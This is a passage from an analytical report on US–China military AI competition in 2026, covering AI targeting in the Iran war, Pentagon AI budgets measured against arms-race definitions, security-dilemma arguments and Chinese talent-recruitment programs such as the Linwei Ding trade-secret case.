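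Horowitz and Kahn say that systems like Maven "are not weapon systems". They divide an operation into three stages: leaders decide to begin it, commanders choose targets, and operators use weapons against those targets. Maven belongs to the second stage, where it recommends targets and people decide whether to go ahead. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has likewise said that humans make the final decisions to strike.

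Others put more weight on the speed and scale. On the same panel, Steven Feldstein said the AI targeting in this war was unique because of its scale. A person who has to approve hundreds of targets a day may have little time to question any of them, which would make human control weaker than it seems. Outsiders would find it hard to establish how much time people actually had. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that it was unclear exactly how the military was using Maven.

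The worst known error of the campaign was the bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day, which killed over 170 people, most of them students. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) recounts a New York Times report that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of a neighboring military base. A fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's older data still showed the school as part of the base. On this account, the basic mistake was relying on outdated data, which could have misled human planners too. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) summarizes later press reports in which US officials also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.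 The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

People also disagree about the role of Anthropic's Claude. A scholar at Georgia Tech, citing The Washington Post, wrote that the military combined Claude with Maven to find and rank targets in real time. Forecast International thought at least one account of Claude's role was inaccurate. If the Post is right, a general model was helping with targeting only eight years after Horowitz expected narrow AI to dominate for the next two decades.

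Horowitz and Kahn make the stronger argument about how to classify AI. Maven is software, and a law on autonomous weapons would be confused if it treated Maven like a missile. But this classification doesn't determine how much Maven matters. Software that helps an air force hit 1,000 targets in a day could add more to its power than a new type of missile would, and by that measure Pascal and Hwang's forecast of incremental gains looks too low.

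The war also supports Horowitz's claim about organization. The Georgia Tech scholar attributes the American performance to decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people, which a rival couldn't get by copying the software. American forces hit many targets, but *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that air power failed against Iran even with AI's help.

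### Is an enabling technology safer to share?

Enabling technologies have changed the balance of power more than most weapons have, even though the term "enabler" can make AI sound harmless. Scharre gives the example of the industrial revolution. In 1790, Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing and China about a third. By 1900, Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Falling behind in steam power, which was not itself a weapon, was a military disaster for China.

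*Engines of Power*, a paper on electricity and AI, says the most profound military effects of new technology arguably come from general-purpose advances such as the steam engine and the computer. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz said that such technologies add to national power directly, through new military uses, and indirectly, through economic growth that pays for the armed forces.

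So calling AI an enabling technology isn't enough to show that collaboration is safe. Some hawks start from the same view. Dodge and Hochberg reject the idea that AI is a class of weapons, but their paper for the National Institute for Public Policy concludes that the United States must compete with China over computing power, chip factories and talent. Lewis starts from almost the same premise and concludes that America should connect more with the outside world.

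The hawkish version of the argument can be too broad, however. If everything that makes China more productive counts as military help, the argument applies to selling it tractors as well as to writing papers with its scientists. Its proponents need to explain how much a particular exchange helps China, how soon, and what the United States gets in return.

### What does this mean for controls?

The enabler argument is stronger as a warning about the side effects of restrictions. A government can restrict missile guidance systems without affecting many civilians, but a ban on sharing image-recognition research would affect hospitals, shops and farms as well as drone makers. Arms controllers could count battleships and missiles during earlier arms races, as CEPA's article points out, but they cannot count algorithms in the same way.

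One response is to control the inputs to AI instead of AI itself. Hatz describes proposals that treat advanced chips somewhat like the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, as a scarce ingredient that governments can track. Lewis doubts that AI has any such chokepoint, because a country with weaker chips can use more of them or find workarounds in software. Chip controls may still slow a rival without stopping it. But chips are general-purpose too, so the controls also affect Chinese companies and researchers with no military ties.

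Another response is to restrict particular uses of AI. Baptista reported that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. This is much narrower than a ban on sharing AI, and the malware rule would affect few legitimate users. Tools that find vulnerabilities are harder to classify, because defenders need them to find holes before attackers do. Moonshot defends its open models partly by arguing that they help organizations inspect and secure their own software.

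## Does the competition meet the definition of an arms race, and does the label matter?

Armies routinely replace old equipment, so an army can buy AI, even with a rival in mind, without being in an arms race. In 2021, Paul Scharre applied a test to AI that distinguishes an arms race from ordinary modernization by how fast military spending grows. By that test, the United States and China were clearly not in an AI arms race at the time. Nobody can show that they are in one now, but the United States has moved much closer to the threshold.

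### Wallace's definition

The test comes from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which Scharre summarizes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. For Wallace, an arms race has to meet all of these conditions:

- Two or more states raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time.
- They do it because of the military rivalry, and not for unrelated domestic reasons.
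- Their foreign and defense policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put the normal growth of military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25 percent. A budget doubles in about 14 years at 5 percent and in about three at 25 percent. The classic cases are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Other scholars set different thresholds or give no number, but unusually fast growth in spending or forces is a common criterion.

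### Scharre's test in 2021

Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the last two conditions, but he thought that spending did not justify the label. Bloomberg Government estimated American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion.

This figure is a share of the budget, not a growth rate, so it tests Wallace's definition only indirectly. Still, doubling such a small item would have added less than 1 percent to the budget, so AI couldn't have pushed growth in total spending close to 10 percent. Counting private investment would give a much larger number, but most of that money doesn't go into weapons. Scharre admitted that the estimate was crude because a general-purpose technology is hard to pick out in a budget.

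In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre again rejected the idea of a spending race and put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget. The published summary doesn't specify which programs he counted. His estimate was reasonable at the time, but it needs revisiting in light of the Pentagon's detailed request for fiscal year 2027, which came about six months later.

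### The test with the newest budgets

The Pentagon first gave AI and autonomy their own budget line in its request for fiscal year 2026. The line was $13.4 billion out of $1.01 trillion, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

The next request was on a different scale. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and for the command networks that link the services, and another $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The shares below are simple divisions of the published figures:

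| Fiscal year | What the figure counts | Amount | Share of military budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 (request) | AI and autonomy | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| 2027 (full request) | AI and command networks | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| 2027 (full request) | The same, plus autonomous and remotely operated systems | $112.5 billion | 7.8% |
| 2027 (regular budget only) | The same, plus autonomous and remotely operated systems | about $27 billion | 2.5% |

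The categories differ from row to row, so the table can't give an exact growth rate. The larger 2027 figures include drones that soldiers steer by hand, for example, which aren't AI. The AI line is mostly for computing. About $46 billion of it would pay for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in protected data centers and related capacity, while advanced AI research would get $2.2 billion.

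Even with these caveats, Scharre's argument from small numbers no longer holds for the full request. Going from $13.4 billion to $112.5 billion would add about $99 billion, nearly 10 percent of the whole 2026 budget, so AI and drones alone could bring American spending close to Wallace's threshold. The true increase is probably somewhat smaller, because the 2027 figure includes some programs that the 2026 line left out.

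Congress may never approve most of this money. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) places the $46 billion for AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in a separate $350 billion package. Congress would have to pass that package in a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Trump was still urging Republicans to pass it on November 12, and it wasn't clear that enough of them would agree (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). Some Pentagon officials were reportedly already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget.

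Nearly all of the drone money depends on that bill. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the budget of one office for autonomous warfare would go from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year jump for any defense program or office. But Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The office would also have up to five years to spend nearly $54 billion, according to Task & Purpose, or about $11 billion a year if it took all five.

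The Senate could rescue part of the package. Its Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into regular funding, according to *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of its defense bill. But much of that money is for munitions and missile defense.

### Is the whole American budget growing like one in an arms race?

Wallace's definition is about total military spending, and the American totals look more like an arms race than the AI figures do. The Department of War's total rose 17 percent, from $861.9 billion in fiscal year 2025 to $1,009.1 billion in 2026. The 2027 request of $1.45 trillion would add another 44 percent. If Congress passed only the regular $1.1 trillion of that request, the increase would be 9 percent. Adjusting for inflation would lower each increase by a few percentage points, but the 2026 increase would still be above 10 percent.

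The figures are for budget authority, which is permission to spend, so the 2026 money may be spent over several years. About $151 billion of the 2026 total came from a single law, so the jump may not continue.

Comparisons with the Cold War give mixed results. In its slides for the *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the Department of War says that 52 percent of the money would go to research and procurement, compared with 43 percent under Ronald Reagan in 1984. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its recommendation of about $1.07 trillion the largest in US history after adjusting for inflation. But it puts the defense budget at 3.22 percent of the economy, well below the Cold War average.

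The motive for the increase is mixed too, and Wallace's definition excludes growth that has domestic causes. China is certainly one reason. The budget overview lists deterring China as one of four priorities and introduces the AI Arsenal with the words "To win the AI arms race". But the increase also has causes other than Chinese AI. The $350 billion package includes $113 billion for the defense industry, which the department connects with Trump's plan to revive American manufacturing, and $36 billion mainly for barracks, housing and other facilities. The senators also cite munitions stocks that the military operations of 2026 showed to be too small.

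### What about China?

An arms race requires at least two sides, and much less is known about China's than about the United States'. China doesn't publish a budget line for military AI. The public contract notices that McFaul and colleagues collected add up to roughly 0.1 percent of China's military budget each year, which is a minimum estimate of its military AI spending. They also found growth in the number of awards, but two years of data are too few to establish a trend.

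China's overall military spending is easier to follow. Its announced defense budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below his rate for an arms race. Outside analysts generally believe that China spends more than it announces, so the true growth rate could be different.

The competition still does not meet Wallace's definition of an arms race, because there is no good evidence that both countries are raising their spending abnormally fast in response to each other. But it is closer than in 2021, when the American AI budget was far too small to come near meeting the definition. Total American spending has now had one year of growth in the arms race range, and AI and drones would be a large part of the next increase if Congress approved it. If Congress did, and China's budget then grew faster in response, the label would fit.

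Spending may also be a poor test for an arms race in software. Private companies pay for most AI development, and the Pentagon can give the latest commercial models to its whole workforce for much less than the price of a fleet. Two armies could therefore become much more dangerous to each other without much change in their budgets, which is a good reason to track their capabilities as well as their spending.

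### Why Scharre prefers "security dilemma"

Scharre thinks the competition carries risks, but that "security dilemma" describes it better than "arms race", because a state can make its rival less secure without a surge in spending. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in a 1978 article.

Charles Glaser, another political scientist, pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't obviously bad. If American drones make China less confident of winning a war over Taiwan, the United States may count that as a success. But if China reacts, the two sides may end up with the same balance as before at much greater cost, or with a more dangerous kind of war. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly out of fear of French work on them, and gas then increased the suffering on both sides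 without giving either much of an advantage.

This could happen with AI if it speeds up war. Machines react faster than people, so if one side automates its decisions, the other may feel it has to do the same. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" whose decisions were faster but worse. Scharre compares the danger to high-frequency trading, where algorithms have set off sudden crashes that people were too slow to stop. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too quickly, but war has no regulator that can impose a similar halt.

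For decades, US Navy warships have had an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Scharre worries about this kind of machine control spreading from defending a single ship to an entire front, though he told Rodriguez that such a shift would probably take decades.

The other danger is weaker testing. Scharre's best evidence is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that had nothing to do with AI. Under pressure to meet a funding deadline, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazardous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. Scharre argues that fear of a rival could have the same effect, and that machine learning makes the problem worse because such systems fail in ways that armies don't yet know how to test for.

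Scharre argues that military bureaucracies can be slow without being careful. His example is the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to go from first concept to first deployment but went into production before its first test flight.

There are signs that Scharre's concern was justified. In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth treated moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, which is close to the attitude Scharre warned against. The 2027 budget overview includes money for testing autonomous systems, but the stated purpose is to deliver them faster. Neither document shows that the Pentagon has skipped any tests.

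### Can the label make itself true?

Scharre advised governments not to talk about an "AI arms race", because such talk could encourage rivals to cut corners. Others go further and argue that it could start a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric, which exist even if nobody is racing, from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it.

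Arbel and Tokson describe how believing in a race could create one. American officials say there is a race and invest accordingly. Chinese officials see the investment as a sign of hostile intent and invest more themselves, which American officials then take as proof that they were right. After a few rounds, the race is real whether or not the original belief was true.

This is a mistake, rather than a correct prediction, only if China was not already racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this and largely agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of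 the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They add that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The evidence for the self-fulfilling claim is mixed. It is strongest in Washington, where the Department of War now uses the phrase to justify a $46 billion request. If Congress approves it, the phrase will have helped produce some of the abnormal spending that the definition requires, though officials might have asked for the money anyway.

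The Chinese half of the loop is harder to demonstrate. China's State Council was already describing AI as a field of international competition in July 2017, when American talk of an arms race had only begun to spread. Beijing also seems to have reacted more to American policy than to American rhetoric. When President Xi Jinping discussed AI with the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April 2025, he stressed the need to master basic software and advanced chips, which American export controls had made hard to get. Quite possibly, the controls would have had the same effect even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race.

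### What would a race to superintelligence risk?

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers in such a race. The first is that the United States could lose it. The second is war. Since neither side can easily judge the other's AI, each might overestimate its chances of winning. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might also consider attacking first, although Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear power over software. The third danger is that the winner can't control what it has built, because both sides spent too little time on safety in their hurry.

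Some people think the third danger is a reason to race. Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to slow down at the critical moment and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would do nothing as it fell behind, and that the American government would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. The plan also requires a long enough lead, and America's may be only a few months.

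### The label as an argument against regulation

People who use the label to argue against regulation rely on the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to keep up with China, but the ban didn't become law.

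Abiri asks whether dropping the rules would help to win the race, not whether the race is real. He says it would help only if the lead lasted, the rules seriously slowed companies down, and the gain in security outweighed the added danger. He doubts all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country might permanently give up its safety rules for a lead of a few months. This is a good argument against a blanket ban on regulation, but it is weaker against someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly, since a few months could then matter a great deal.

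Abiri finds something similar in China. Beijing's July 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a licensing requirement that had been in the draft, and Reuters reported that the government wanted to support the industry. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about motives is more circumstantial than in the United States, because Chinese policymaking is so closed. Wanting to support an industry doesn't necessarily mean wanting to beat the United States, and the final rules still required companies to file their algorithms with the state, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values".

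### The cost of underrating the rivalry

One could reply that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. The PLA would be unlikely to withdraw its requests to AI companies if American senators stopped saying "arms race". If the United States were slow to respond, it could discover in a war over Taiwan that it had fallen behind. The Senate committee complains that for years defense budgets did not keep up with inflation, let alone with the threats. Strong language may also be needed to move the Defense Department, which Scharre himself calls slow-moving and sclerotic.

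Most critics of the label accept much of this. Scharre wants the United States to compete, and says that a country can admit the risks of military AI without giving it up, just as it can admit the risks of nuclear weapons without disarming alone. Arbel and Tokson think that an American lead is worth having, but they reject treating it as so valuable that the government stops weighing AI's costs against its benefits, the way it weighs them for drugs or cars.

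The choice of word matters more for what else the Pentagon is willing to give up than for how many drones it should buy. Someone who sees a sprint with a finish line will find it harder to justify finishing the tests and talking to Beijing about accidents than someone who sees a long competition. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line because rivals copy each advance so quickly. DeepSeek, for example, released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked.

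### The official view in Beijing

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a competition, though usually over technology rather than weapons. In 2018, Xi told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. At a 2025 session, he called AI a strategic technology and warned of unprecedented risks.

In international meetings, Chinese officials present China as the target of another country's race. In July 2023, nine months after the United States imposed broad chip export controls, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking "technological hegemony", forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the development of others. Zhang also urged states not to use AI to seek military hegemony. This position is convenient for the country that is behind, and it fits badly with what the PLA itself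 is trying to buy. It is still useful evidence of how Beijing sees American policy, or at least of how it wants others to see it.

### The label in the September 2026 debate

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the race was the main argument against him. Rendall and colleagues record that Trump, along with his line about winning AI, said "We are leading China, and all others". The two statements are in tension, because slowing down is very dangerous if whoever wins AI wins everything, but less dangerous for a country that is comfortably ahead. Johnson's objection, that America would lose its edge under a moratorium, was more consistent. But it applied mainly to America slowing down alone, and Amodei's plan included an agreement with China.

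Beijing didn't take up the offer either, and Chinese experts suspected that the real aim was containment. A security dilemma would explain this, with each government treating the other's caution as a trick or a weakness. But both governments would also act this way if they didn't believe the danger was serious.

An earlier agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi was much narrower than the one Amodei wanted. In November 2024, they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think a weaker state losing ground to its rivals might be tempted to build a similar system.

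## What do Chinese talent programs do, and whom have they brought back?

Chinese talent programs have brought thousands of scientists to China since 2008, but there is little evidence that they brought back many of the people behind China's leading AI companies. Most of the top Chinese AI researchers who were working in the US in 2019 are still there, but the few who have left have been unusually influential. A growing share of the next generation may never leave China.

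Talent programs worry people in Washington more than published papers do because researchers carry tacit knowledge with them.

### How a program works

The Chinese Academy of Sciences started its Hundred Talents Program for younger scientists in 1994. The best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, followed in 2008. It originally aimed to recruit 1,000 academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55, according to *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019). By 2018 it had reportedly attracted more than 8,000. A branch for researchers under 40, Young Thousand Talents, started in 2010. China has launched more than 200 talent programs.

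The typical recruit is a Chinese citizen who earned a doctorate at a leading foreign university and then did well in research or business, though foreigners can qualify too. China at one time had about 600 "talent recruitment stations" around the world to find candidates. Other people apply on their own. A recruit then agrees on terms with a host in China, such as a university or research institute.

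The Thousand Talents Plan offered recruits a living allowance of 1 million yuan (about $144,000) and at least 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in start-up funding, according to *Academic Career Development of Chinese Returnees With Overseas Ph.D. Degrees*. Recruits could also get help with housing, their children's schooling and finding work for their spouses. The youth branch paid less. Inside Higher Ed reported that it offered 500,000 yuan ($74,000) tax-free and a research grant of 1 to 3 million yuan, which host institutions or local governments typically matched.

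The youth branch requires a full-time move to China. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) explains that the parent plan often allowed or even encouraged recruits to keep their American jobs. These part-time posts are the main reason for American suspicion. Unlike a professor who moves to China for good, one who runs laboratories in both countries has two employers that can claim the same ideas, and can see one employer's unpublished work while being paid by the other.

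In 2019 Beijing renamed the Thousand Talents Plan the National High-end Foreign Experts Recruitment Plan. The main replacement is now Qiming, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees. By 2023 Qiming was quietly recruiting chip specialists abroad as Washington tightened its export controls. Outsiders know much less about Qiming than about the older plan, so most evidence on results comes from people recruited before 2019.

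### What is legal and what isn't?

In November 2019 a US Senate subcommittee called the programs a threat to national security. Some contracts forbade recruits to tell their home university or government about the award. American officials also object to terms that give the Chinese host rights to the results or require recruits to bring in other researchers. Investigators publicized the worst contracts they found, so these examples don't show how common such terms were.

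Discussions of the programs often run together conduct that the law treats very differently:

- Taking a job in China is generally legal. So is a part-time post, if the American university allows it and the researcher reports it to the agencies that fund the work. Michael Lauer, who oversaw grants to outside scientists at the National Institutes of Health, said that the Thousand Talents Plan was not itself a threat but that participants should fully disclose it. The rules are now stricter for people with federal grants. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars them from "malign" foreign talent programs, which it defines partly by contract terms like those above.
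- Hiding a post breaks disclosure rules, and lying about it to the government can be a crime even if no secret leaves the country. In August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle federal allegations that it had failed to disclose a lead researcher's Thousand Talents membership to NASA and the National Science Foundation in time.
- Stealing an employer's trade secrets is a crime with or without a talent program. The US Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company near Los Angeles. Gong pleaded guilty to stealing technology designed to detect missile launches and help fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. Press reports linked him to Chinese talent programs as well.

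In 2018 the US National Intelligence Council said one motivation of the Thousand Talents Plan was to facilitate "the legal and illicit transfer of US technology ...". Grouping legal and illicit transfer together makes some sense if the concern is the PLA, because an expert on drone swarms who openly moves to a Chinese defense university could help the PLA far more than a botanist who conceals a summer job. But prosecutors could act only against the botanist, whose conviction would not make the United States much safer.

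### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known AI case involving a talent program is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

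While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one young Chinese company and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a talent program in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China reach "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". That December, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

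Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. They argued in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal* that talent programs encourage people to send research and knowledge to China in return for salaries, grants and laboratory space. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, an FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

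On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the economic espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors hadn't proved Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, as the charge requires. Much of the problem was that Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, while the evidence of plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and later. Prosecutors argued that Ding could have had such a partnership in mind as early as May 2022, but Chhabria had already called a similar inference "a real stretch", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

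The seven theft convictions stood. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. It accused them of taking part in or supporting significant theft of trade secrets, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

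The case shows that one employee could copy a great deal of valuable material over nearly a year, including the kind of engineering details that companies don't put in papers. It is weaker evidence about talent programs. Ding applied to the Shanghai program months after the last upload, so the application didn't prompt the copying, although he may already have been hoping for government money. The program was also run by the Shanghai city government and was not the Thousand Talents Plan.

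There is also little sign that China gained anything. Chhabria found that Ding never used the documents to build a product, according to a defense filing that MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) describes. One failed start-up isn't enough to estimate how often recruits steal. Court cases also include only the thieves who are caught, and a more competent thief might have escaped detection and never applied to a talent program.

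### Whom did Young Thousand Talents attract?

The best study of a talent program's results is by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang, who published it in *Science* in 2023. They looked at the first four groups of scientists to receive offers from Young Thousand Talents, between 2011 and 2013, and compared 339 who accepted with 73 who declined. The figures below, from before any move, come from Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* and from Axios:

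| Before the move | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Average research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Productivity rank | top 15% | top 10% |

The last row ranks them among early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames. So the program attracted good scientists, more than half of whom had doctorates from the world's top 100 science and engineering programs, but it tended to miss the best. The largest difference is that most of those who declined already had their own laboratories, while most of those who accepted were working in someone else's.

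Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with a similar scientist who had stayed abroad. After the move, the returnees published 27 percent more papers than their matches. They were also last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory, on 2.4 times as many papers. Most of this advantage seems to have come from money and staff. When the researchers controlled for funding and team size, the returnees barely outperformed their peers in overall output and were last author on only 1.4 times as many papers.

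Matching can't remove every difference between the two groups. People who chose to return may have been more ambitious, or more frustrated, than their records showed. Counting papers also misses what a scientist contributes to a company or an army.

The results may not carry over to AI. The returnees gained most in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, where research needs equipment and large teams, and showed no comparable gain in mathematics or theoretical physics. AI resembles both groups, since developing a new idea may need little equipment but testing it can take thousands of chips. No study seems to have examined what the programs did for AI in particular. *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (2024) covers a larger set of 1,563 recruits, but computer science is only one of its many fields. The scientists whom Shi and colleagues studied also received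 their offers when AI companies were competing for researchers far less than they do now.

### Where did the top AI researchers go?

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started with AI researchers in America, rather than with a program's recruits, and checked where those researchers were six years later. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

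Sheehan and Zhuang used an earlier sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a top AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. In 2019, 100 of them were working or studying at American institutions and had earned their first degree in China, which Sheehan and Zhuang use as a rough sign of origin. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities and three were in other countries.

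Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors, and six are finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of those at companies work for one of seven large firms, including Google, Nvidia and Meta. Three of the 87 founded start-ups in the United States.

Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five are professors at some of the country's best universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author on widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

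The sample has several limits:

- It is small. If the 100 were a random sample of a larger group, the true share who went to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 17 percent.
- It starts in 2019, so it leaves out everyone who had gone back before then and everyone who arrived later.
- It covers authors at one academic conference. Engineers who keep a large training run going often know a lot that would be useful to a rival, but may not publish at all.
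- It records where people work, so it could miss a professor in California who also has a part-time or advisory post in China. Talent programs have often paid for exactly that kind of post.

### Can ten returnees outweigh 87 who stayed?

Yang is the strongest evidence that they can. He founded Moonshot, which has raised more than a billion dollars and makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in the world. One founder like him could matter more to China's AI than dozens of ordinary professors. A hawk might add that Yang learned to do research at this level in Pittsburgh.

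But the ten would outweigh the 87 only if the average returnee contributed nearly nine times as much as the average researcher who stayed. That is possible if one of the ten is Yang, but some of the 87 hold important jobs too, and the 40 professors train students. Nobody has measured what either group contributed. Moonshot also has many strong Chinese competitors, so China would have had capable models without it.

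If the United States had turned all 100 away as students, some would have gone to Canada or Europe, and many would presumably have stayed in China, which would then have had far more than ten of them. Yang might still have founded a company, though perhaps a slightly worse one. Keeping out Chinese students because a few will go home makes sense only if the American training of those few adds more to China than the 87 add to the United States, and this sample gives no reason to think so.

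### DeepSeek's mostly home-grown staff

DeepSeek's researchers show how much China can now do with people who never studied in America. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a project of Stanford University's Hoover Institution and its institute for human-centered AI, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of 211 contributors to the company's papers. Of these, 197 had worked or studied at a Chinese institution, as The Decoder reported, and more than half had never left China to do either.

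Only 24 percent of the contributors, about 50 people, had ties to American institutions, and most of these had spent just one year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston found that nearly 70 percent of the contributors with American ties now work in China. They conclude that these researchers used their time in America to advance their careers rather than to settle there.

This seems to conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's findings because the two studies select people differently. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers in America forward in time, so their figures can be read as the rate at which researchers return to China. Zegart and Johnston began with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so naturally many of them live in China. The Hoover study is good evidence about how DeepSeek got its staff, but it can't show what share of Chinese researchers leave the United States.

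Johnston and Zegart's 2026 update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, finds that the 80 contributors with any American affiliation are the most accomplished group in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations each. Most are now in China, and Johnston and Zegart describe them as "carrying methods and credentials built inside the U.S. research system". Their description is plausible, but strong researchers are also more likely to be invited to American universities in the first place, so the citations don't show how much they learned there.

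The update also found that most of the 13 people who had spent five or more years in the United States went back, and that time spent there didn't predict who would stay. Because the group is so small, this is suggestive at best.

### Are fewer people coming to America?

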